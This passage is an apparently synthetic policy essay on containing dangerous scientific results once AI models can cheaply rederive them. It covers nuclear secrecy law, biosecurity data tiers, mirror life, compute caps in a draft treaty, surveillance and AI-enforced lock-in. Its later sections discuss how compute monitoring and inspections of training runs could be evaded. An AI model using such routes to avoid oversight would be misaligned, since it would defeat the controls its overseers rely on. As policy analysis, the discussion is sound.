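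The mosaic theory is hard to limit. A hundred harmless items form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and an official can usually imagine that one of these combinations is dangerous. A judge can't easily check, since explaining the combination in open court would reveal it. As AI systems get better at combining information, officials will have honest reasons to withhold more items.

### What if an AI writes it?

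Because the born secret rule doesn't depend on who had the idea, it may well cover text that an AI system derives by itself. Zhang and Henderson think there is a high chance that a court would apply it even to a model that used only public sources. An open-weight model's weights might be secret if people could extract the information from them. If a company runs the model and can filter its outputs, perhaps only those outputs would be secret.

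Developers might also have trouble pleading ignorance. Zhang and Henderson say that the judge in 1979 seemed to assume the publisher had "reason to believe" once the government had shown that the article could do harm. AI companies have publicly warned that their models may become able to help with nuclear weapons, which would make it easier for a court to find that they had "reason to believe" too.

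The precedent is weak, though, because the 1979 ruling was a preliminary order by one trial judge. It doesn't bind other courts, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court ruled on it. The rule is also hard to apply to machines. Someone running a model at home could have a secret on the screen without knowing it, and a developer can't test whether its model produces secrets that the developer isn't allowed to know.

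Zhang and Henderson want the government to tell developers how to evaluate their models and at what point the law applies. They also question whether restricting information is still the right approach if an ordinary person's AI can reconstruct nuclear secrets. The born secret rule can deter people from passing a result on, but it doesn't make the result harder to derive. It also covers only nuclear information, so it doesn't apply to dangerous results in biology or computing.

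### Tiers for biological data

Current proposals in biology concentrate on data that nobody has released yet. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | Open |
| 1 | General features of a broad class of viruses | Managed, with a log of who uses the data |
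| 2 | Traits that matter for pandemics in animals | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | Dangerous traits of viruses likely to infect people | Officials approve each use |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Officials screen users beforehand |

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would run their programs inside a secure computing facility and take away only results that had passed a check. The rules would apply only to newly created data, and officials would lift them for any pathogen causing a serious outbreak.

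There is some evidence that withholding training data limits what models can do. Two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, were trained without certain viral data and did worse on related tasks. Evo 2 improved when researchers trained it further on data of that kind. This is a good reason to control access to the data itself, since leaving it out of one model achieves little if anyone can download it and train the model on it.

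Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their levels assume a close match between the data a model is trained on and the abilities it gains. Some models already make useful predictions from less sensitive data alone. If models become good at this, officials will have to move more data into the restricted levels. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, considers it an open question whether controls can be limited to data on human pathogens or must cover much more.

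The levels were still a proposal when Bloomfield and colleagues described them in February 2026. They asked Congress to create an independent board to write the detailed rules and suggested that research funders start if Congress didn't act quickly. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers had endorsed controls on a narrow band of data. Meanwhile, the White House was promoting its Genesis Mission, a plan to train AI on massive scientific datasets. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar tiers for the models themselves.

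### Stopping before the next step

A prerequisite that nobody has produced cannot leak. Some scientists want to use this advantage to prevent mirror life, a hypothetical form of life built from mirror images of the molecules in all known organisms. Immune systems and natural predators might not recognize a mirror bacterium, so it could spread and irreversibly harm people, crops and ecosystems.

At the end of 2024, an international group that included former mirror-life researchers warned that nobody should create mirror life. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation had awarded $4 million for work toward mirror cells, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). Mirror life still did not exist as of November 2026, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) puts it perhaps 10 to 30 years away.

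Experts worry about the combination of two fields, as Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*. Some biologists make mirror-image molecules, and others are trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. A route that needs both fields is easier to block than two independent routes, because stopping either field would be enough. But both fields have legitimate uses; mirror-image drugs, for example, may last longer in the body.

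Much of the debate is therefore about where to stop. One disputed step is building a mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the part of a cell that makes proteins. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told Ireland that he would rather nobody built one, but could accept it for manufacturing if nobody ever put it into a cell. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China is trying to build one and argues that mirror-image research could lead to enzymes that break down plastics, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists weigh the risks of mirror life*. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, from the American genomics institute JCVI, says that existing chemical methods can meet any medical need for mirror molecules. If so, stopping before the ribosome would do little harm to medicine for now.

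In 2026, the limits were mostly voluntary:

- Several American funders had ruled out paying for research aimed at creating mirror life.
- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee had recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but Fady was disappointed in February that major scientific bodies hadn't put one in place.
- An international group described in Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* was set up to recommend where to place guardrails.

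Secrecy has little support as an alternative. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, call it "infeasible and destabilizing" because the materials and scientific skills are available around the world. They recommend openness, so that rival countries can see that nobody is trying to create mirror life first. But openness means discussing the danger publicly, which draws attention to it, and a single laboratory that disagrees could still create mirror life.

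### When is it worth the cost?

Withholding science also keeps it from people who would use it well. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the question of how data access levels would have affected the response in early 2020. Scientists published the virus's genome around January 11, and vaccine developers started work within days. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on January 30. An outbreak exception that depended on that declaration would have come almost three weeks after the genome was published. A plain genome would probably have been at level 1, where registered researchers might have got it quickly, but even a short delay matters in a pandemic.

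People building defenses often need the same findings as people trying to do harm. In the earlier example, the chance that a defense arrives before the first rediscovery was *d*/(*d* + *Nr*). If withholding the science halves both the rate of rederivation, *Nr*, and the rate of progress toward a defense, *d*, this chance doesn't change. Withholding improves it only if rederivation slows by a larger factor than defense does. Galison's examples suggest that governments often fail to achieve this. Secrecy prevented outside criticism that might have exposed flaws in some weapons projects, including a Navy aircraft program that spent $2.7 billion without producing a workable plane.

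Outsiders can also learn where to look from a restriction. The Soviet physicist Flyorov inferred a bomb program from the absence of published papers, and a public list of restricted kinds of data would be easier to interpret than that absence.

Restrictions do little about material already published. Thousands of people may have downloaded a dataset before officials restrict it, and the chance of a leak grows with the number of people who have it.

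The wartime ban on publishing fission research is probably the best case for withholding. Galison credits it with leaving German scientists to struggle throughout the war with a less useful reactor material. The results the Americans withheld included an important measurement of a better material. A German group made its own measurement and got a misleading answer, so the ban succeeded partly through luck. But the Americans had withheld theirs before anyone could copy it, and the Germans couldn't correct their mistake by reasoning.

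Withholding an idea would have been less reliable, because somebody else can have the same idea at any time, and AI makes that easier. By contrast, Bloomfield and colleagues point out that biological data remain relatively costly to produce and require expertise, even as AI becomes widely accessible. Withholding is most likely to be worthwhile when every known route depends on one unpublished measurement that few other people need. Before relying on its secrecy, guardians could ask a strong AI system to look for a way around that measurement, and they would have to ask again whenever a better system came out.

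## What would containment require once rederivation is cheap?

If anyone with a capable AI model can rederive a dangerous result in an afternoon, secrecy no longer contains it. But people may need more than knowledge of the result to do harm. Those responsible for containment can still try to control access to whatever else is needed, or to limit the damage.

They have four main strategies. The table below shows how each one works for derivation-bound and data-bound results.

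| Strategy | Derivation-bound result | Data-bound result |
|---|---|---|
| Control materials and equipment | Can stop people from using it, if that takes something scarce | Can also stop the experiments that would settle it |
| Control computing power and access to models | Delays the derivation until it takes less computing | Slows the planning of experiments, but not the experiments themselves |
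| Build defenses | Works even when everybody knows the result | Works, and there may be more time |
| Ban the activity and send inspectors | Can catch people using it, but rarely people deriving it | Can also catch the laboratory work |

### Controlling materials and equipment

Governments can license, guard and count a scarce ingredient or machine. Nuclear weapons are the best case for this strategy. The Nth Country Experiment showed by 1967 that a few physicists could design a bomb without access to secrets. Half a century later, Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, counted only nine states with nuclear weapons and no private group believed to have ever had one. Much of the protection that remained came from the difficulty of making the nuclear material.

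*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that protection has required, among other things, an international inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It argues that governments could partly enforce the rules because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck for anyone building a bomb. Even so, India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining the treaty, and North Korea joined and then left.

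Controlling materials fails when they are everywhere. Bostrom imagines a world where physics turned out differently and anyone could make a nuclear bomb from household materials. To prevent this, a government would have to confiscate things that civilization depends on, and some people would hide a supply before the police arrived.

A real bottleneck can also disappear. Bostrom thinks scientists should avoid research that would let people enrich uranium with less energy or in a smaller factory, because slightly cheaper nuclear power wouldn't make up for the loss of protection. AI could speed up such research in many fields at once, so officials who rely on a scarce ingredient for containment would have to keep checking that it is still necessary.

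### Controlling computing power

Training a capable model takes specialized chips, which few companies can make. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) report that the Taiwanese company TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors, and that one company, ASML, makes a machine needed to produce them. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for warning that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction.

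Their draft treaty would use this bottleneck. Officials would locate existing chips, track new ones and inspect the data centers that hold them. The treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for runs of more than 10²². Nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. They would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

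Restricting AI models works best before any model can derive the result. If no current model can derive it and nobody may train a better one, outsiders have to find it without AI's help.

The computing needed to train an AI system with any particular ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it drops by a factor of three each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ after about four years and 10²² after about eight. A group with 16 unmonitored chips could then train a model with that ability in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

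Containment is also harder because rederivation requires only running a model, not training one. The draft treaty would let people keep using existing models, because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that those models couldn't contribute much to the research they were worried about. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has recovered unpublished theorems for about $5 each. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once people can cause a catastrophe just by running an existing model, governments will have to control how models are used as well as how they are trained, which takes more invasive measures.

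The 16-chip limit would still help a little. Sixteen standard H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, less than half of what Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights take up. A small group would therefore struggle to run today's largest open-weight models at a useful speed, but smaller models are improving. Companies that run models on their own machines can also check their customers' identities, though this only delays outsiders until open-weight models catch up, which has lately taken months.

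In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* in the U.S. Senate. It would halt the construction of new data centers until Congress passes a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. This would slow the growth of computing power but would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

### Building defenses

A good defense makes a result harmless even if everyone knows it, so rederivation can't undo the protection. Software flaws are the best example. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that programmers can often fix a flaw within weeks, that the fix removes it completely, and that computers install many updates automatically.

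Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher published a flaw in the master-key systems that many offices and apartment buildings use. The only complete remedy was to replace the systems, one building at a time. More recently, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone. Shevlane and Dafoe note that this attack exploits people's habit of recognizing each other by voice, which is useful and can't be changed by a software update.

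Sometimes there is no adequate defense. Scientists have found no vaccine for HIV after decades of work, and nobody can protect a city from a nuclear bomb. Scher and colleagues think it overwhelmingly likely that AI will lead to at least one technology that is catastrophically dangerous and too difficult to defend against. Whether they are right depends largely on how many dangerous results there are, which nobody knows. If each has a 97 percent chance of having a workable defense, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 74 percent for ten results but only 5 percent for a hundred.

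Even without a complete defense, people can prepare to limit the damage and recover. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls the capacity to adapt "resilience" and urges governments and companies to develop it alongside limits on what AI can do. Resilience doesn't depend on guessing the secret in advance. For example, a hospital with spare beds and protective equipment is better prepared for an outbreak whether or not anyone foresaw its cause.

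### Banning the activity and sending inspectors

States can agree not to develop or use something and let inspectors check. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, any member can request an inspection of any site in another member's territory.

A ban can be worthwhile even if some states break it. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* says that only Syria has recently claimed to have biological weapons, and that scientists could not admit to working on them. A government that breaks the ban on these weapons therefore has to recruit in secret, and its researchers can't publish or discuss their work openly. The article concludes that the ban has probably made biological weapons much less important in world affairs, despite large-scale Soviet violations.

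The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet case also shows how much a state can hide without one. Inspectors would have made such a program riskier, since it needed buildings, equipment and staff. They could do far less about a derivation, because someone using a model at home to rederive a secret looks much like someone using it for homework. Public disapproval also has little effect on people who want to cause a disaster and don't care about their careers.

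### Delay as an aim

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) argues against the common assumption that the aim should be to keep dangerous AI abilities from ever spreading, because that requires controlling a fixed level of ability that keeps getting easier to reach. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, says that it often takes only a couple of years before a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can run on a high-end gaming chip. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

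Toner proposes treating the time before an ability spreads as an "adaptation buffer," a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Preparations, some of which need no AI, might include helping power grid operators improve their security, screening orders for sensitive laboratory services, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring.

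Companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide access to the ability, and forecasters can lengthen it by predicting the ability earlier. Suppose a defense takes 18 months to build and open-weight models lag by four months. If defenders start work when the first capable model appears, they will finish 14 months too late. A reliable forecast one year ahead cuts the shortfall to two months, and a modest restriction on releases might provide the remaining time. Those two months would let defenders finish in time in this example, but would make almost no difference if the defense took ten years to build.

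Buffers are harder to use when the dangerous result is secret. Toner's examples involve dangers that everyone can discuss, such as attacks on power grids. If only a few guardians know a result, they can test whether new models are close to rederiving it, but they can't ask thousands of engineers to build a defense without revealing something about it. General preparations, such as better air filters or faster vaccine production, reveal less than a defense designed for one threat.

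Bostrom makes a related case for "differential technological development," which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people will eventually develop every possible technology, they can influence the order, and it is better for protection to come first. He adds that this can't solve cases where attackers keep the advantage however far technology advances. Toner acknowledges that buffers also have limits, and is pessimistic about our chances if AI progress is so fast that several new threats arrive together amid economic and political turmoil.

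### Who gains when guardians publish?

Guardians who want help with a defense have to decide how much to reveal. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest comparing how much a disclosure would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. The help to attackers depends mainly on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The attackers who gain most are in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to apply the result but not to discover it.

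Easy rederivation shifts the benefit of publication toward less skilled people. Skilled people with a capable model may be able to find the result themselves, so publication gives them less. But the same model may help a beginner apply a published result that would once have been too difficult for them.

Suppose 100 potential attackers could use a result if they had it. If only five would find it by themselves, publishing gives it to the other 95. If AI lets 80 of them find it, publishing gives it to only 20 more, so the harm added by publishing falls by almost four-fifths. The benefit to defenders may not fall as much. A hospital or a small software company could ask a model the same question but has no reason to think of it, while attackers are looking for ways to do harm.

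This favors publishing results that have a quick fix, and warning defenders early about results whose fix takes longer. It doesn't favor publishing a result with no defense, because arming 20 more attackers is still worse than arming none. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a uranium centrifuge design, which would help a country build a bomb but wouldn't help its neighbor build a better shelter.

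Researchers can also disclose a result partially, by releasing the general insight without the working code or by sharing the details only with people building defenses. A general insight mostly helps skilled readers, while a ready-made tool mostly helps unskilled ones. AI weakens this distinction, because an unskilled reader can use a sufficiently capable model to turn the insight into working code.

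Shevlane and Dafoe reject the common argument for publishing a result because somebody else soon will. They want researchers to ask instead what policy they would like their whole field to follow. This approach makes sense while the people in a field control most of its results. When outsiders can derive those results with a model, a result may become public even if every researcher in the field follows a good policy.

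### A treaty that restricts research

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would face the same problem, because limiting computing power isn't enough if better algorithms keep reducing how much people need. It therefore also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, training methods that would work outside monitored sites, and more efficient AI chips. An international technical body would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

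Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think it is necessary here because, if research continued, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips until even consumer computers posed a danger. They doubt inspectors could monitor those, and think it would be morally undesirable to try.

The draft has three ways of handling an idea that several people could have independently:

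- Each country would set up a secure channel for "inadvertent discoveries," so that a researcher who stumbled on a prohibited idea could report it instead of publishing it.
- Officials would keep in touch with researchers in neighboring fields, interview some of them and track where they work. Auditors from the United States and China would sit inside high-risk organizations.
- Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. Someone who secretly rederived a better algorithm would have trouble using it on a large cluster without the inspectors noticing.

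Checking the methods used in training is the most promising of these for containment, because it controls the use of an idea and can work even if people already know it. But it stops working if the new algorithm is efficient enough to run on unmonitored chips. The secure channel only works with researchers who want to cooperate, though it could provide a useful warning. If five people independently reported the same idea within a year, officials would know that others had probably found it too.

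Monitoring researchers works only if there are few of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced work. But they also estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Suppose each person who could find a prohibited idea has a one-in-a-million chance per year of finding and misusing it. With 5,000 such people, the chance that at least one does so in a given year is 0.5 percent. If AI assistance raises the number to ten million, it is practically certain that someone will. Scher and colleagues concede that a search for a different kind of AI might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

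Enforcement might also be weaker than it appears. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but the treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. Both would also use their intelligence services, and the draft protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. As a last resort, members could sabotage or attack a forbidden project, even in a country that had never signed. That threat might deter cheating, but an attack based on a mistaken suspicion could start a war.

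The treaty would be hard to put in place without all the important countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it hasn't become law. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and direct the government to seek agreements with other countries, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sanders's office. Without such agreements, a permanent American ban might only delay superintelligence briefly.

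The bill also wouldn't ban every model that can rederive a secret. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the same office, defines superintelligence mainly as matching or exceeding human abilities across a broad range of tasks. A model that excels at mathematics and chemistry but is poor at most other tasks could fall outside that definition. The bill's temporary pause on advanced AI might cover such a model, but only until a federal regulator sets its rules.

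The MIRI treaty would not be permanent either. It might last for decades, but Scher and colleagues want countries to lift the restrictions once researchers have a long record of making AI systems safe and governments have strong controls on misuse. A temporary treaty would suit a danger that people can eventually solve, but a dangerous result with no possible defense would need permanent restrictions.

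### The vulnerable world

Bostrom asks what such protection would require. Under his *vulnerable world hypothesis*, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or the loss of half the world's economic output for more than a decade.

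The hypothesis applies to a world in what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition," which has three features. Governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law in secret. Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems together. People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if it badly harmed them too.

He considers secrecy at best a stopgap, because others could still discover the dangerous information independently. Changing people's motives wouldn't help much more. He suggests that halving the number of people who would destroy civilization might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, since nobody knows how many of them it would take. Suppose it could take anywhere from one person to 100,000, a range of five factors of ten, each equally likely. Halving the number is a change of only 0.3 factors of ten,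 so it reduces the risk by 6 percent.

Bostrom therefore concentrates on two other changes. *Preventive policing* would let governments stop almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. *Global governance* would ensure that every country did this, because one that refused could shelter the person who destroys everyone else. His example of such policing is a device that everyone must wear around the neck. It sends video and sound to computers, which alert an officer to suspicious activity. He calculates that at about $140 per person per year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of its economic output.

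Accuracy might be a bigger problem than money. Suppose one person in a million, or 8,000 people worldwide, is a would-be destroyer. A system that stopped 99.9 percent of them would still miss eight, which is too many if one is enough to cause a catastrophe. If it also wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000, it would accuse 800,000 innocent people, or about a hundred for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks the public would probably accept imprisoning innocent people at that rate after a few cities had been destroyed.

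He doesn't claim that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also doesn't conclude that countries should build such a system, because he leaves most of the arguments against it for others to weigh. His case is strongest for results that are enormously destructive, easy to use and impossible to defend against. A result that is easy to rederive but lacks even one of these features wouldn't justify watching everyone.

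The choice is harder because a worldwide monitoring system would take years to build, while a dangerous result might become public within days. Governments could build the system early and leave it mostly switched off, but Bostrom acknowledges that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism," ready for any later ruler who wanted to use it. He suggests designing the system to reveal only the information needed for a particular decision, and only after several independent bodies agree. He leaves open how likely these safeguards are to work.

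### Could AI keep the rules in force?

Even a very strong government might not last, because laws change, officials retire, and successors reinterpret what the founders wanted. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove most of these causes of change. AI systems could preserve a detailed description of an institution's goals in full, and copies of those systems could do the institution's work without ageing or changing their goals. They think such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer if most of the world's economic and military powers supported it and gave it the means to defend itself.

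Digital storage makes the first part of this plausible. Suppose an institution keeps several copies of its rules, each copy has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and every year the majority version replaces any copy that differs. The institution would lose its rules about once in 100,000 years with five copies, and about once in two billion years with 11. By adding copies over time, it could make the yearly risk fall fast enough that the sum over all future years stays finite, as permanent containment requires.

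This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If they all run software with the same flaw, one attack could change every copy at once, just as a blind spot shared by many models can keep all of them from rederiving a secret. Preserving a rule also doesn't guarantee that anyone can enforce it. The institution would have to detect violations, overpower the violators and stay ahead of every outsider's AI.

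AI that can easily rederive results might also help contain them. It could search millions of purchase records and monitor the use of computing power for signs of a forbidden experiment, more cheaply than any human police force could. An institution with most of the world's computing power could also rederive dangerous results before outsiders did and prepare for them. But this strategy would fail if outsiders reached even one such result first. The monitoring systems would also have to recognize the secret, so anyone who stole one might learn the secret from it.

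For an AI to serve an institution faithfully for a million years, its makers would also have to specify its goals correctly. Scher and colleagues believe that nobody knows how to do this for very advanced AI, which is why they want to stop its development. Their treaty is therefore hard to combine with permanent enforcement by AI, since building the enforcer would take the risk that the treaty is meant to prevent. Without advanced AI, enforcement has to rely on human inspectors and governments, which change over time.

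### What if the rules are wrong?

Any institution strong enough to contain a result permanently could use the same power for other purposes. Bostrom warns that ubiquitous surveillance could help despots survive rebellions and let an intolerant majority suppress unpopular ways of life. A world government would also be a single point of failure. If people with a harmful ideology captured it, there might be no other country left to show that something better was possible.

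Scher and colleagues answer a similar objection by saying that the alternative could be worse, since a company that built a superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This is a reasonable defense of a treaty that stops anyone from having such power, but a much weaker one of a permanent AI-run enforcer, whose controllers would have that power themselves.

If a well-meaning institution permanently bans 100 lines of research and is right about 95 percent of them, it will still block about five that were safe. It may never discover which five, because the ban also stops the experiments that would reveal the mistake. In 1975, scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on strict guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms, including a ban on some experiments. Officials later relaxed many of the resulting rules as researchers gained experience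 and the risks looked smaller than people had feared.

The institution could have a procedure for lifting mistaken bans, but that procedure could also lift a correct one. If it had a 0.1 percent chance per year of wrongly releasing a dangerous result, that result would have only a 37 percent chance of staying contained for a thousand years. The procedure would have to lift mistaken bans while almost never lifting a correct one, for as long as the danger lasts.

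Space settlement could put some people beyond the institution's reach. The nearest star to the sun is about 4.2 light-years away, so sending a question from Earth and getting a reply would take more than eight years. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, so their first owners could in principle keep them indefinitely. That could make an arrangement of power permanent, but it would also protect settlers who rejected the rules and rederived whatever they liked.

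To prevent this, the institution would have to control every departure or send enforcers with every group of settlers. It would have to start before the first group left, because inspectors who set out later might arrive at a system they couldn't enter. One escape would mainly endanger the settlers themselves, unless the result could cause damage that spreads between stars, in which case containing it on Earth would no longer protect Earth.
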